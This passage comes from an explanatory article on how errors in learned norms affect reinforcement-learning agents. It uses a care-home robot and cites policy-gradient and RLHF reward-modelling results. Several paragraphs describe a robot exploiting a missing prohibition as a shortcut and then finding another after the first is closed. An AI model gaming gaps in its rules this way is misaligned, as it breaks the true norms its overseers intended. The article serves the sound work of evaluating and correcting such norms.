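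Much the same is true of a norm that classifies actions only as permitted or forbidden. If a learned norm misses one prohibition among 1,000 pairs, its error rate is 0.1%, but an agent that follows it can still break the true norm in every round.

### Errors that training may never reach

In practice, an agent may never discover some of the gaps in its norm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies training by policy gradient, which gradually makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. It proves that if two reward functions differ only on outputs that the starting policy very rarely produces, training on either gives nearly the same policy. The proof uses a simplified model with one input and exact gradients, and it requires the total probability of those outputs to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. With the model's constants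 set to 1 and a tolerance of 1%, the limit is about one in a million for one unit of training time and one in 24 billion for two.

If a learned norm misses a prohibition, the error may do no harm in a short training run when the robot almost never tries the forbidden action at first. But if that action is a shortcut, a planner that compares all the routes open to the robot will find it immediately.

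Shang and colleagues also show that some errors help, because giving a mediocre output too low a reward can stop training from getting stuck on it. A false prohibition might likewise steer a robot away from a mediocre route and help it find a better one. To evaluate language-model reward functions, Shang and colleagues developed tests that weight errors by their likely harm. These tests usually predicted performance after training better than plain ranking accuracy did, though their correlation with performance was sometimes weak.

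Another response is to keep updating the norm as the agent changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did this for language models by retraining the reward model at intervals with importance weights that reflected the current policy. The resulting models significantly outperformed the baselines at summarisation and chat. In the care home, the tester could label the robot's recorded visits, correct the norm and train the robot again. One round may not be enough, because a robot that can no longer use the shortcut that saves 3 minutes may find another that saves 2.

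### Tracing violations to their source

A tester who has both the agent and the learned norm can check whether the learned norm permits each action that violates the true norm. Suppose the care-home robot breaks the true norm on 30 of 1,000 recorded steps. If the learned norm permits 24 of those actions and forbids the other 6, then 24 violations come from prohibitions missing from the learned norm and 6 from the robot's failure to obey it. Some of those 6 may still result from errors in the learned norm. For example, if it wrongly permits the robot to enter the lobby, the robot may then have no permitted action left.

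Lost reward is harder to trace because a false prohibition leaves no violation to inspect. The best check is to train three agents in the same way, one under the true norm, one under the learned norm and one under no norm. If the learned-norm agent breaks few rules but earns much less reward than the true-norm agent, false prohibitions are a likely cause. The HalfCheetah case shows that the penalty settings can have the same effect, so the tester should also check whether λ is still rising at the end of training.

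A paper that claims to learn norms better than earlier methods should report both classification scores and the agent's behaviour, as Peng and Billard do, and as Zhang and colleagues do. If a home has already chosen its robot, task and training method, the robot's behaviour matters most, and classification mainly helps to explain what went wrong. Classification matters more if other robots will use the norm or if staff will edit it, because one robot's behaviour tests only the parts of the norm that affect its own task.

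Some agents can be tested only on their behaviour. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, train a policy to earn reward while staying close to the expert's behaviour, without estimating a cost function. Their agent may comply with the norm, but it has no separate learned norm for a tester to query.
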